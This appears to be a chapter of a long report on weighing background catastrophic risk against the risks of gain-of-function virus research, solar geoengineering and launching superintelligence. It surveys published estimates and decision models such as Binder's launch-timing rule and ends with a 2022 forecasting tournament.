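Forecasters of pandemics had much better evidence, because pandemics had happened before. New strains of influenza spread around the world from natural sources in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in about a century implies roughly a 4% chance each year, or 34% over a decade. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of experts convened by the World Bank and the World Health Organization, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 appeared three months later, and the WHO estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years. Most planners had expected influenza instead of a coronavirus, but they were right to warn of a pandemic.

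Some scientists had used the same warning to defend dangerous research. In 2011 two teams, one Dutch and one American, announced that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The researchers hoped to learn whether a contagious version could arise naturally and what warning signs to look for. Such work became known as gain-of-function research, though the term also covers many harmless experiments.

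Anthony Fauci, who directed the American institute that funded much of the work, wrote in 2012 that it was "more likely that a pandemic would occur in nature" than that one would start with an experiment. He gave the need to stay ahead of nature as a main reason for taking the apparent risk. He was probably right about which was more likely, but that doesn't show the experiments were worth doing. An experiment adds the risk of an accident to the natural risk, so it makes people safer only if it reduces the natural risk by more than it adds.

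### The odds of an accident

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated how much such research adds to the risk of a pandemic. From American records they calculated that someone in a high-containment laboratory catches a disease from the work about once in every 500 laboratory-years. They put the chance that an infection with a contagious new flu would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a risk of starting a pandemic of about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year. Because a pandemic could kill so many people, this came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

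Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, objected that these records came from ordinary high-containment laboratories. His own laboratory had extra barriers, and its staff were vaccinated and would be quarantined after an accident. Nobody knew whether a virus that spread among ferrets would also spread among people. Allowing for all this, he calculated that his research would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

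Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory is safer than the average one, but his figure isn't believable because it assumes that each safeguard works almost perfectly and fails independently of the others. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which other laboratories look to for safety guidance, disclosed that it may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had accidentally shipped a dangerous bird flu virus to another laboratory. Research has probably caused a pandemic already. The influenza that reappeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, and many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial.

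Suppose ten laboratories do this kind of work. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, they add a 0.1% to 1% annual risk of an accidental pandemic to a natural risk of about 4%. If an accidental pandemic would be as bad as a natural one, the research has to reduce the harm from natural pandemics by between 2.5% and 25% to offset the risk it adds. On Fouchier's figure, almost any benefit would be enough. The dispute is therefore about how often accidents happen and how much the research helps, and people who agree on the 4% can still disagree about whether to fund the work.

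Safer research could also provide some of the benefit. Lipsitch and another epidemiologist, Alison Galvani, argued in 2014 that scientists could learn much of what they needed by comparing viruses found in nature, or by studying parts of a virus that can't cause an infection. They also wanted more money for vaccines that work against many strains. If these methods would deliver most of the benefit, only the remainder should count in favor of the dangerous experiments.

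### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though the National Institutes of Health later let at least ten of them resume.

The NIH commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits, and the firm finished the study in 2016. It judged that only a small part of the research could increase the risk of a pandemic. But laboratories kept such poor records of human error that the firm mostly compared the risk of altered viruses with that of natural ones, without estimating how likely either was to escape. It described the benefits in words rather than numbers, so readers could not subtract the risks from them.

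The government ended the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review the most dangerous proposals one at a time, but the panel saw only a handful. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function work again, and a stricter policy followed in July 2026. The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the new policy the government's first "explicit prohibition" on such work (Salgado 2026, *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*).

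*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the US government will no longer fund seven kinds of research, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade immunity, and work that would revive extinct pathogens such as the 1918 flu. An independent board, rather than the funding agency, will review other work that might qualify. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days to write detailed guidance, and forty projects suspended in 2025 stayed suspended. The policy does not yet cover privately funded laboratories, because that would need a new law.

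Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy's vague wording could make it too loose in some cases and too strict in others. About half of the forty suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. Experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave countries less prepared for the next outbreak. The NIH is separately rewriting its nearly fifty-year-old laboratory safety guidelines. A draft described in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk work.

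The critics of the ban have a fair point about tuberculosis, but the prospect of a pandemic is no better an argument for the riskiest experiments than it was in 2012. Covid-19 should have been a good opportunity to show that such research was useful. The vaccines came quickly because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing a new way to make vaccines, and little of that work required making a virus more dangerous. Defenders can point out that experiments before 2020 had shown that some bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. That warning was correct, but governments still had no vaccine ready when the pandemic began.

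### A bet on a million casualties

The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that by 2020 "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as an attack. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet him $400 that it would not happen. Under the terms of the bet, casualties included people who needed hospital treatment as well as the dead, and had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than December 31, 2020.

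Covid-19 caused well over a million casualties within six months, but who won the bet depends on where the virus came from. Rees won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Pinker won if it passed to people from animals, since that would be neither terror nor error. An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in 2025 that the weight of the evidence favored an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the information the group needed. The CIA leaned toward a laboratory origin that year, with low confidence.

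The bet specified a number, a deadline and a definition of casualties, but its outcome could still be disputed because the two men had not agreed on who would decide the cause. Uncertainty about the cause also affects the argument about research. If the virus came from animals, the research failed to prevent the kind of pandemic it was meant to guard against, but if the virus came from a laboratory, research caused the pandemic.

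### Dimming the sun

Climate forecasts have the best record of these warnings. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and 14 did after the team corrected for the actual levels of greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. That correction is a good way to score a forecast that begins "if nothing changes", because it separates mistakes about the climate from mistakes about what governments and companies would do.

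In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, called the hope of sufficient emissions cuts "a pious wish". He proposed research into a substitute, in which aircraft or balloons could release sulfur high in the atmosphere to form tiny particles that reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanoes already do this, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Crutzen still preferred to cut emissions, and hoped that nobody would ever need the substitute.

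Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, examined this reasoning in "Is 'Arming the Future' with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?" (2010). He set out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best policy, but governments have made little progress and probably won't make much soon.
2. People may therefore one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and deliberately cooling the planet.
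3. Both are bad, but cooling the planet is less bad.
4. Unless research starts now, people won't be able to choose it when the time comes.
5. So research should start now.

Gardiner doubts that those would be the only two choices. People who really expected a climate emergency could also prepare for it with a crash program in clean energy, a fund for the victims or a plan to resettle refugees. He asks why they should prepare only by learning to dim the sun. He also doubts that governments too selfish to cut emissions would use such a powerful technology wisely. And research may become hard to stop as scientists and companies come to depend on it.

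Gardiner also objects on moral grounds that the emergency would result largely from the failure of the present generation, which benefits from burning fuel and leaves the harm to others. He argues that this generation can't treat its failure as a fact of nature and then congratulate itself on handing its descendants a dangerous remedy. He thinks it would, at the very least, owe them compensation as well.

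The complaint is fair, but it does little to help the people who would face the emergency. They would not have caused it, and if reflecting sunlight would save many of their lives, they would have reason to want the option however badly their grandparents had behaved. Gardiner's point about the missing choices is stronger, because an advocate who compares reflecting sunlight only with an unchecked catastrophe makes the same mistake as the advocates of a first strike, who ignored containment and deterrence.

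### When the cooling stops

Reflecting sunlight would very probably cool the planet, and climate models suggest that a moderate amount would reduce many of the harms of warming in most places. It would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would continue to acidify. It could also shift rainfall and slow the recovery of the ozone layer.

The most unusual danger is what researchers call termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if the flights stopped. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within a year or two, so someone has to keep replacing them for as long as the carbon dioxide remains, possibly for more than a century. If the particles were offsetting one degree of warming when the flights stopped, most of that degree would return within a decade or two. That is several times faster than the world is warming now, and it would give people, crops and wildlife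 much less time to adapt.

Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that countries could probably avoid the rapid warming that would follow if the flights stopped. The cooling would last for some months after the last flight, and many countries would have the means and a strong reason to start again. They could also keep spare aircraft in different places. These precautions make sense against a strike or a terrorist attack, but they might not survive a much larger disaster. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described in 2013 how a war or pandemic could stop the flights and prevent anyone from resuming them, leaving the survivors to face rapid warming as well. Even a 1% chance of such an interruption each year would make one more likely than not over a century.

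This reverses the usual argument from background risk. Fauci treated the chance of a natural pandemic as a reason to accept a dangerous experiment. Here, a high chance of pandemic or war is a reason to avoid depending on a technology that people must keep running for a hundred years.

### Start-ups and bans

Researchers have found it hard to run outdoor tests of ways to cool the climate. Harvard abandoned a small balloon experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. In 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on such methods, including a few small outdoor experiments.

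Private money is also funding this work. Make Sunsets, an American company, has released balloons of sulfur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate, and sold "cooling credits" for them. Stardust, a more serious American-Israeli firm, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and a way to spread it. Stardust says governments will decide whether to use them, but its investors will presumably make their money back only if governments go ahead. Gardiner had worried about research gathering this kind of momentum.

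Opponents have moved quickly too. Tennessee banned the release of substances meant to affect the weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000 and prison sentences of up to five years. Some supporters of these laws falsely believe that airliners spray the public with chemicals. African environment ministers have a better reason to object, which is that a few rich countries might set the temperature for everyone. They have called for an international agreement not to use the technology.

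A more accurate forecast would have mattered most for Iraq, because a correct estimate of Saddam's nuclear program would have removed one of the main reasons for the war. Better forecasts would do much less to settle the disputes over virus experiments and dimming sunlight. Someone can accept that a pandemic has a 4% chance of starting each year, and that the world will warm by another degree, without knowing whether experiments on bird flu produce better vaccines or whether rival governments could keep a fleet of aircraft flying for a century. The size of a danger determines how valuable a working remedy would be, but people have to study the remedy itself to learn whether it works.

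## 2003–2022: Models that weigh background risk against AI risk

George W. Bush and Anthony Fauci compared the danger of acting with the danger of waiting, but without numbers. From 2003, a few philosophers and economists tried to quantify that comparison for superintelligence, which did not exist yet. They asked whether humanity would be safer if it came sooner or later. The answer depends mostly on how quickly other dangers add up during a delay and how quickly launching superintelligence becomes safer.

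### Ten million years for one percentage point

The earliest of these arguments, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), puts reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Stars are burning with nobody using their energy, and Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies gives up more than ten trillion possible lives, even if only biological humans count. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

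That answer depends on an impersonal view, which counts the interests of possible future people. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now count, and extinction would shorten each of their lives by perhaps forty years. Bostrom thought this a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he also thought there was at least a 1% chance that some people already alive would live long enough to enjoy the distant future, if technology to halt aging arrived in time. Those people have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first, so they have more reason to hurry. Bostrom's 2026 paper builds on the person-affecting view.

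Bostrom's figure of ten million years excludes the risk of other catastrophes during the delay. Ord later put the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten million years. Once background risk is counted, making a technology one percentage point safer justifies waiting only until the cumulative background risk reaches 1%. That takes about 10,000 years at Ord's natural rate, ten years at 0.1% a year, and one year at 1% a year. Someone who accepts Bostrom's advice to minimize existential risk therefore still needs an estimate of the background risk to decide how long to wait.

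### An empty sky

*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's 2014 view that state risks were low. Amodei argued from the absence of visible aliens. Astronomers can detect roughly ten billion trillion stars, and none seems to have produced a civilization that spread far enough for us to notice. So at least one step between a bare star and such a civilization must almost always fail. This step is often called the Great Filter.

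If the filter lies ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilizations at about our stage. Amodei argued that it probably isn't runaway AI, because an AI that took over its makers' planet and then other stars would be as visible as its makers would have been if they had spread themselves. It is more likely to be a danger that comes before AI, perhaps one nobody has thought of. In that case, the background risk is much higher than Bostrom assumed.

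The argument is clever but doesn't provide a yearly hazard. The hard step may be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life. One member of the reading group also pointed out that an AI might destroy its makers and then remain on its home planet.

### The 2015 model

Nick Beckstead, whose argument for speed Grace quoted, added numbers to that argument in a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. He took them from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The survey asked participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median guess was 19% for human extinction and 5% for extinction by superintelligent AI.

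Beckstead subtracted the AI risk from the total risk, which left 14 percentage points for everything else. He spread these evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that a safe advanced AI would reduce the other risks to almost nothing. Getting AI a year sooner would therefore remove about 0.16 points of other risk. He calculated how much more dangerous the AI would have to become to cancel that benefit.

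| AI arrives sooner by | Other risk avoided | Rise in AI risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.16 points | 3.3% of its original level |
| 5 years | 0.82 points | 16.5% |
| 10 years | 1.65 points | 32.9% |

The model doesn't include an estimate of how much haste would raise the AI risk, because Beckstead couldn't think of a simple and reasonable way to make one. As an example, he supposed that it would take twenty more years of safety research to halve the AI risk, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of waiting would then reduce the AI risk by an average of 0.125 percentage points, slightly less than the 0.16 points of other risk it would add. On these figures, getting AI sooner would make extinction a little less likely.

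The margin is small. If research would halve the risk in fifteen years instead of twenty, each year of research would remove 0.167 points, and the two effects would almost exactly cancel. The result also depends on whether research removes the same amount of risk every year or the same share of what is left. If it removes the same share and still halves the risk in twenty years, bringing AI forward by one year raises its risk from 5% to about 5.18%. That increase of 0.18 points exceeds the 0.16 points saved, so the example then favors leaving the date unchanged.

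The survey's list of dangers also looks dated. Its median estimates for extinction by nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) were 5% for weapons and 0.5% for an accident. Subtracting medians gives only a rough result, but without nanotechnology the 14 points would shrink to roughly 8.5, or about 0.1 points a year. That is below 0.125, so the example again favors delay.

Beckstead himself had little confidence in the survey, and guessed that people who attend such a conference worry more than most. Sandberg and Bostrom had told readers to treat the results with caution. They had, for instance, left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

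Beckstead's other doubts were about the model. The 5% for AI was presumably already based on some arrival date and some amount of preparation. A safe AI might end the danger from engineered diseases but not from nuclear weapons. Later years of safety research could be more or less productive than earlier ones. The model also ignores who would build the AI first and what the world would be like at the time. He thought developers in a peaceful world might be especially likely to put safety first, which could be a reason to build AI while the peace lasts. He concluded that the overall effect of faster AI progress on catastrophic risk was unclear.

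### Growing out of danger

Beckstead spread the background risk evenly because he had no better way to do it. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an economics student at Columbia University, treated it as something that people's choices create. In his model, workers make either consumer goods or safety. If *C* is the amount of consumption and *H* the amount of safety, the yearly hazard is:

hazard = δ × *C*^ε / *H*^β

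Here δ, ε and β are constants. If ε and β are both 1, and consumption triples while safety output grows sixfold, the hazard falls by half. Aschenbrenner showed that a society that allocates its workers optimally will eventually increase safety output faster than consumption in this way, because as people get richer, each extra purchase adds less to their happiness and they have more to lose by dying. Under a range of assumptions, the hazard rises, peaks and then falls toward zero fast enough that humanity has a real chance of surviving for billions of years.

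The background hazard is therefore a reason to speed up economic growth rather than AI. In Aschenbrenner's model, faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves the chance of long-run survival, because the world gets past the peak in risk sooner. A period of stagnation would keep the world near that peak for longer.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to Aschenbrenner's model that consumption drives climate change, but the people most worried about extinction mostly fear AI and engineered diseases, which become more dangerous as technology advances. The safety side of the model also relies on technology, which can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one toward it. Thorstad also doubts that real societies would divide their workers in the best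 way, because each country would rather leave the cost of protecting the world to others, as Aschenbrenner recognized.

The last objection seems the most damaging, because the governments in this report have often spent heavily on a frightening danger but rarely in proportion to the size of the danger.

### One in six

Ord's *The Precipice*, which also came out in 2020, soon became the usual source for background risk. He gave his own estimates of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. His total of one in six is close to the 19% from the 2008 survey, but he divided the risk among the dangers quite differently.

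| Cause | 2008 survey (extinction by 2100) | Ord (existential catastrophe within 100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% |
| All wars | 4% | no separate estimate |
| Nanotechnology | 5% weapons, 0.5% accident | part of a 2% group |
| Climate change | not asked | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | not asked | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.01% |
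| Dangers nobody has foreseen | not asked | 3.3% |
| Total | 19% | about 17% |

The group of risks that Ord puts at 2% also includes lasting tyranny, aliens, germs from other planets and radical physics experiments. His estimates for all risks other than AI come to just under 9% over the century, or about 0.09% a year. About a thirtieth of that comes from dangers already present, such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. The rest comes from technologies people haven't developed yet or dangers they haven't thought of.

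Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), thought even that range was surprisingly precise for such a topic. Aird also couldn't tell whether the 10% for AI covers only AI systems that seize control or also people who use obedient AI systems to do terrible things. The difference matters because more years of safety research might greatly reduce the first danger but do very little about the second.

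Earlier guesses had varied more. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at 30% over five centuries, and in 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. These come to about 0.07% and 0.7% a year, so a reader looking for a single figure for the danger of the modern world could have found two that differed by a factor of ten. However, Rees was thinking of collapse rather than extinction, and both men included every cause they could think of.

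### How long to wait

In 2021 the researcher Damon Binder modeled when to launch a superintelligence, given a background risk of catastrophe and a launch risk that falls over time.

Let *h* be the yearly background hazard and *p*(*t*) the chance that a launch in year *t* ends in catastrophe. Humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself:

chance of survival = exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

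The first part, exp(−*ht*), is a continuous version of multiplying together the yearly chances of avoiding catastrophe. It shrinks the longer the world waits, while the second part grows as the launch gets safer.

To find the best moment, consider waiting a little longer. The wait reduces the chance of survival at the rate *h*. It also makes the launch safer, which raises the chance of survival at the rate −*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)), where −*p*′(*t*) is how fast the launch risk is falling. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the second rate is higher. So the world should wait until:

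−*p*′(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*)) = *h*

Suppose the launch risk falls by the same fraction *k* every year. Then −*p*′ is *k* times *p*, and a little algebra gives the highest risk worth accepting:

launch when *p* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)

For example, suppose *k* is 10% a year and the launch risk starts at 10%. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.1 divided by 10.1, or about 1%, and the launch risk takes about 23 years to fall that far. With a hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is 1 divided by 11, or about 9%, and the wait is one year.

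| Background hazard | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.1% | 46 years | 62 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |
| 0.5% a year | 4.8% | 7 years | 24 years |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 1 year | 17 years |
| 2% a year | 16.7% | none | 11 years |

If the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, the world should eventually launch AI, however dangerous the launch is. A world that faces such a hazard forever is certain to be destroyed, so any chance of escape is better than none. Binder was surprised by how easily a gamble with a risk of a few percent could turn out to be reasonable.

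### What a tenfold error costs

If the launch risk starts at 10%, a tenfold error in the background estimate makes the difference between launching next year and waiting a generation. Overestimating the background risk and underestimating it are not equally harmful.

| Plan | Total risk if the hazard is 0.1% | Total risk if the hazard is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after 1 year | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Launch after 7 years | 5.6% | 11.4% |
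| Launch after 23 years | 3.3% | 21.3% |

A government that waits 23 years because it believes the hazard is 0.1%, when it is really 1%, adds about 11 percentage points to the total risk. If it instead launches after a year because it believes the hazard is 1%, when it is really 0.1%, it adds about 6 points. A government that thinks the two figures are equally likely does best to launch after about seven years.

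With Ord's figures, which put the background risk at 0.09% a year, the wait is about 24 years. If his estimates are all three times too high or too low, as he said they might be, the wait is between 13 and 35 years. None of these figures supports an immediate launch unless safety research is very slow or the launch risk is already very low.

The speed of safety research matters just as much, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *h* to *k*. Slower research can either lengthen the wait or eliminate it. At a hazard of 0.1% and a starting risk of 10%, the wait is 23 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, and 37 years if it falls by 2% a year, because the threshold takes longer to reach. But if the risk falls by less than about 0.9% a year, the world should launch at once, because waiting would not help. People who think safety research is nearly hopeless can therefore support an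 immediate launch, as can people who think the launch is already safe.

### Dangers that have not arrived yet

The rule is simple because *h* never changes, but most of Ord's background risk comes from inventions that lie in the future. McAleese made this the center of his 2022 analysis. Using Ord's figures, he found that the state risks, such as nuclear war and asteroids, add only about 0.003% a year. He had guessed that a year of safety research removes a full percentage point of AI risk, about 300 times as much. If state risks were the only other danger, he wrote, the world could put off superintelligence for a thousand years without much harm. (The state risks would add up to about 3% over that time.)

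The other step risks, such as those from engineered diseases and unforeseen technologies, total about 8% over the century, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI. McAleese thinks they are the best reason to hurry. If superintelligence came first and went well, it could help humanity get through the other inventions safely, whereas if it came last, humanity would have to get through each of them alone and then face AI as well.

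Suppose the ordinary hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, so that the best wait is 23 years. Suppose also that a dangerous invention will arrive in ten years with a one-off risk of 3%. Launching just before it arrives gives a total risk of 4.6%, while waiting the full 23 years gives 6.2%, so the government should launch early. If the invention's risk is only 1%, the longer wait is better. The two plans are equally good when the invention's risk is about 1.4%.

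The order in which technologies arrive can also remove the reason to hurry AI. In Beckstead's example, advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060. Getting AI in 2045 instead would not reduce the danger from the manufacturing, because AI would come first either way. A model that spreads that danger evenly over the century would wrongly show a benefit from getting AI five years earlier.

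A background risk of 8% spread evenly over a century is 0.08% a year, about a twelfth of the one-percentage-point drop in AI risk that McAleese expects from a year of research. His figures therefore support delay more clearly than his cautious conclusion does, at least for now. But they depend on his guess that AI risk falls in a straight line from 50% to nearly zero in about fifty years. One reader objected that going from 2% to 1% would surely take longer than going from 50% to 49%. McAleese replied that there would be more researchers and their work would become more relevant as AI got closer, which might make up for the easy discoveries running out. He conceded that he may have underestimated how much progress would slow.

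McAleese prefers a third course, which Bostrom had called differential technological development. Governments would slow dangerous inventions, including AI, and speed up protective ones. If they could slow the development of both engineered diseases and AI, the delay would give safety researchers more time without exposing the world to those diseases. McAleese admits that this needs a great deal of international cooperation. But partial success would still reduce *h*, which would make waiting less risky.

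Background risks also change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed his estimates about four years after the book came out. He thought climate risk had fallen, partly because the worst emissions path now looked very unlikely, and partly because scientists had found that extreme warming from a given amount of carbon was less likely than they had feared. He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was close to ending. Pandemic risk had changed in both directions, since vaccines could be developed much faster but AI systems might help people make weapons. A government that follows the waiting rule would have to revise its launch date each time it learned of changes like these.

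### Whether waiting makes a launch safer

The rule also assumes that *p* falls with time, but it may not. McAleese worries about a hardware overhang, in which computers get so cheap and powerful during a delay that many small groups can suddenly build a superintelligence. Small groups may have no money for a safety team, and they are harder for inspectors to find. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one. Bostrom had a similar worry in 2014. He thought that developers with more computing power would need to understand less about what they were building, and that progress might then come too fast for anyone to respond.

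These worries apply to a delay in AI research while the chip industry carries on as before. They are much weaker if governments also slow hardware progress, though McAleese thinks chip companies would resist.

War could also make an AI launch more dangerous. Ord told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk this century would disappear if war between great powers were ruled out. Few wars would kill everyone, but a war, or the fear of one, can push governments to build dangerous weapons and skip precautions, as it did with the atomic bomb. So *h* and *p* in the waiting rule are not fully independent. Worsening relations between the United States and China could raise both the background hazard and the risk of an AI launch, and a good treaty could lower both.

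### Who decides

Binder's rule assumes that a single decision-maker wants humanity to survive, but he pointed out that most people and governments care more about their own survival. A nuclear war could destroy a country without killing everyone, so the government of that country faces a higher hazard than humanity does. Suppose humanity's hazard is 0.1% a year, while the government puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should wait until it is about 1%, but the government will launch at 9%. The government may be right about the background risk to itself, but by launching early to escape that risk, it would risk everyone else's lives.

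Russell's ultimatum had a similar problem, because the people issuing the threat would not have been the Europeans left under Soviet occupation by a war. An ordinary person who has perhaps a 1% chance of dying each year, and no interest in later generations, would also accept a 9% risk from launching a superintelligence if it would end that danger. Bostrom, in a 2026 paper, and the economist Charles Jones, in his models, consider this kind of calculation.

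Safety researchers usually publish what they learn, and Binder concluded from this model that a new technique could bring the launch risk below the level that a self-interested government accepts while leaving it far above the level that is best for humanity. For example, the risk might be stuck at 12% for years, too high for anyone to launch. If a new technique then cuts it to 8%, the government launches at once. Humanity faces an 8% risk in a single day, as much as it would have faced in more than eighty years from a 0.1% yearly hazard.

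The effect depends on the risk having stopped falling. If it had been falling steadily, the government would have launched a few years later anyway, at a 9% risk, and the technique would have made that launch slightly safer. So the example is a poor reason to keep safety research secret in general, and a better reason to ask who will decide to launch and whose dangers they will consider.

Rivalry widens the gap. Suppose a careful developer could launch today with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival, whose launch would carry a 30% risk, has a one-in-ten chance of launching first within the next year. Waiting that year adds about 2 percentage points of risk because the rival might launch first, roughly twice as much as a year's research removes. The careful developer then has a reason to hurry even if there is no danger from war, disease or asteroids. But this added risk comes from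 AI, and the two developers could remove most of it by agreeing to wait. Calling it background risk would make it look like something people can't change.

### How pessimism can weaken the case

All of these models assume that a successful launch ends the other dangers. If it would remove only part of the background hazard, and every year of survival counts equally, then only that part is a reason to hurry. With a background hazard of 1% a year and an AI risk that starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is one year if a safe AI would end the hazard completely. If it would end only half, the launch threshold drops from an AI risk of 9% to about 4.5%, and the best wait grows to eight years.

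Thorstad found a more general problem with arguing from a high background risk, which is that surviving one danger is worth less if another is likely to kill everybody soon afterward. Yet people who want to reduce existential risk often begin by saying how large it is, as if that made their work more valuable. In the simplest version of his model, every century has the same value and the same risk *r*, and the only catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *r*) / *r* centuries. At a risk of 20% per century that is four centuries, and at 0.1% it is nearly a thousand.

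If somebody can halve the risk in the present century but not in later ones, the benefit is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The larger cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves will probably be shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. A cut of one percentage point is worth less under the pessimist's forecast, since going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

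Thorstad tried several ways to defend the pessimists' position. If each century is better than the last, reducing risk is worth more to everybody, but especially to optimists, who expect to reach the good centuries. Lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20%. Pessimists do better under what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the danger is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing for those who survive. If a 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting the present century's risk by a tenth is worth sixteen centuries, but if the 20% risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century.

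So pessimists also need a reason to expect safety later. Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how this would make the world hundreds of times safer. Settlements on other planets would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord thinks natural dangers are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument from growth probably the best of the three, despite his objections to it.

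In a footnote, he set aside the possibility that superintelligence itself might end the time of perils, because it raised too many questions to settle in that paper. Beckstead, Binder and McAleese had assumed that it would, but their models offer no evidence for this. The argument for early AI from a high background risk therefore depends on this assumption in two ways. If AI wouldn't make the world much safer, it isn't worth taking a risk to get it sooner, and the future it was supposed to protect is probably short anyway.

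## 2022–2026: How well calibrated present risk estimates are

Beckstead took his estimate of background risk from a survey of people at a conference, and McAleese took his from Ord's book. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, collected such estimates more carefully. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in past tournaments. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general.

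### Four months of argument

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams drawn from their own group, and again in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and discussed their forecasts once more. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. A forecast for 2100 can't be checked in time to reward anyone, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Under this method, participants earned a higher score if they correctly predicted what the other participants would say.

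A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall to below 5,000 people. These are the median answers for 2100, with the experts on each danger answering for that danger:

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
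| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

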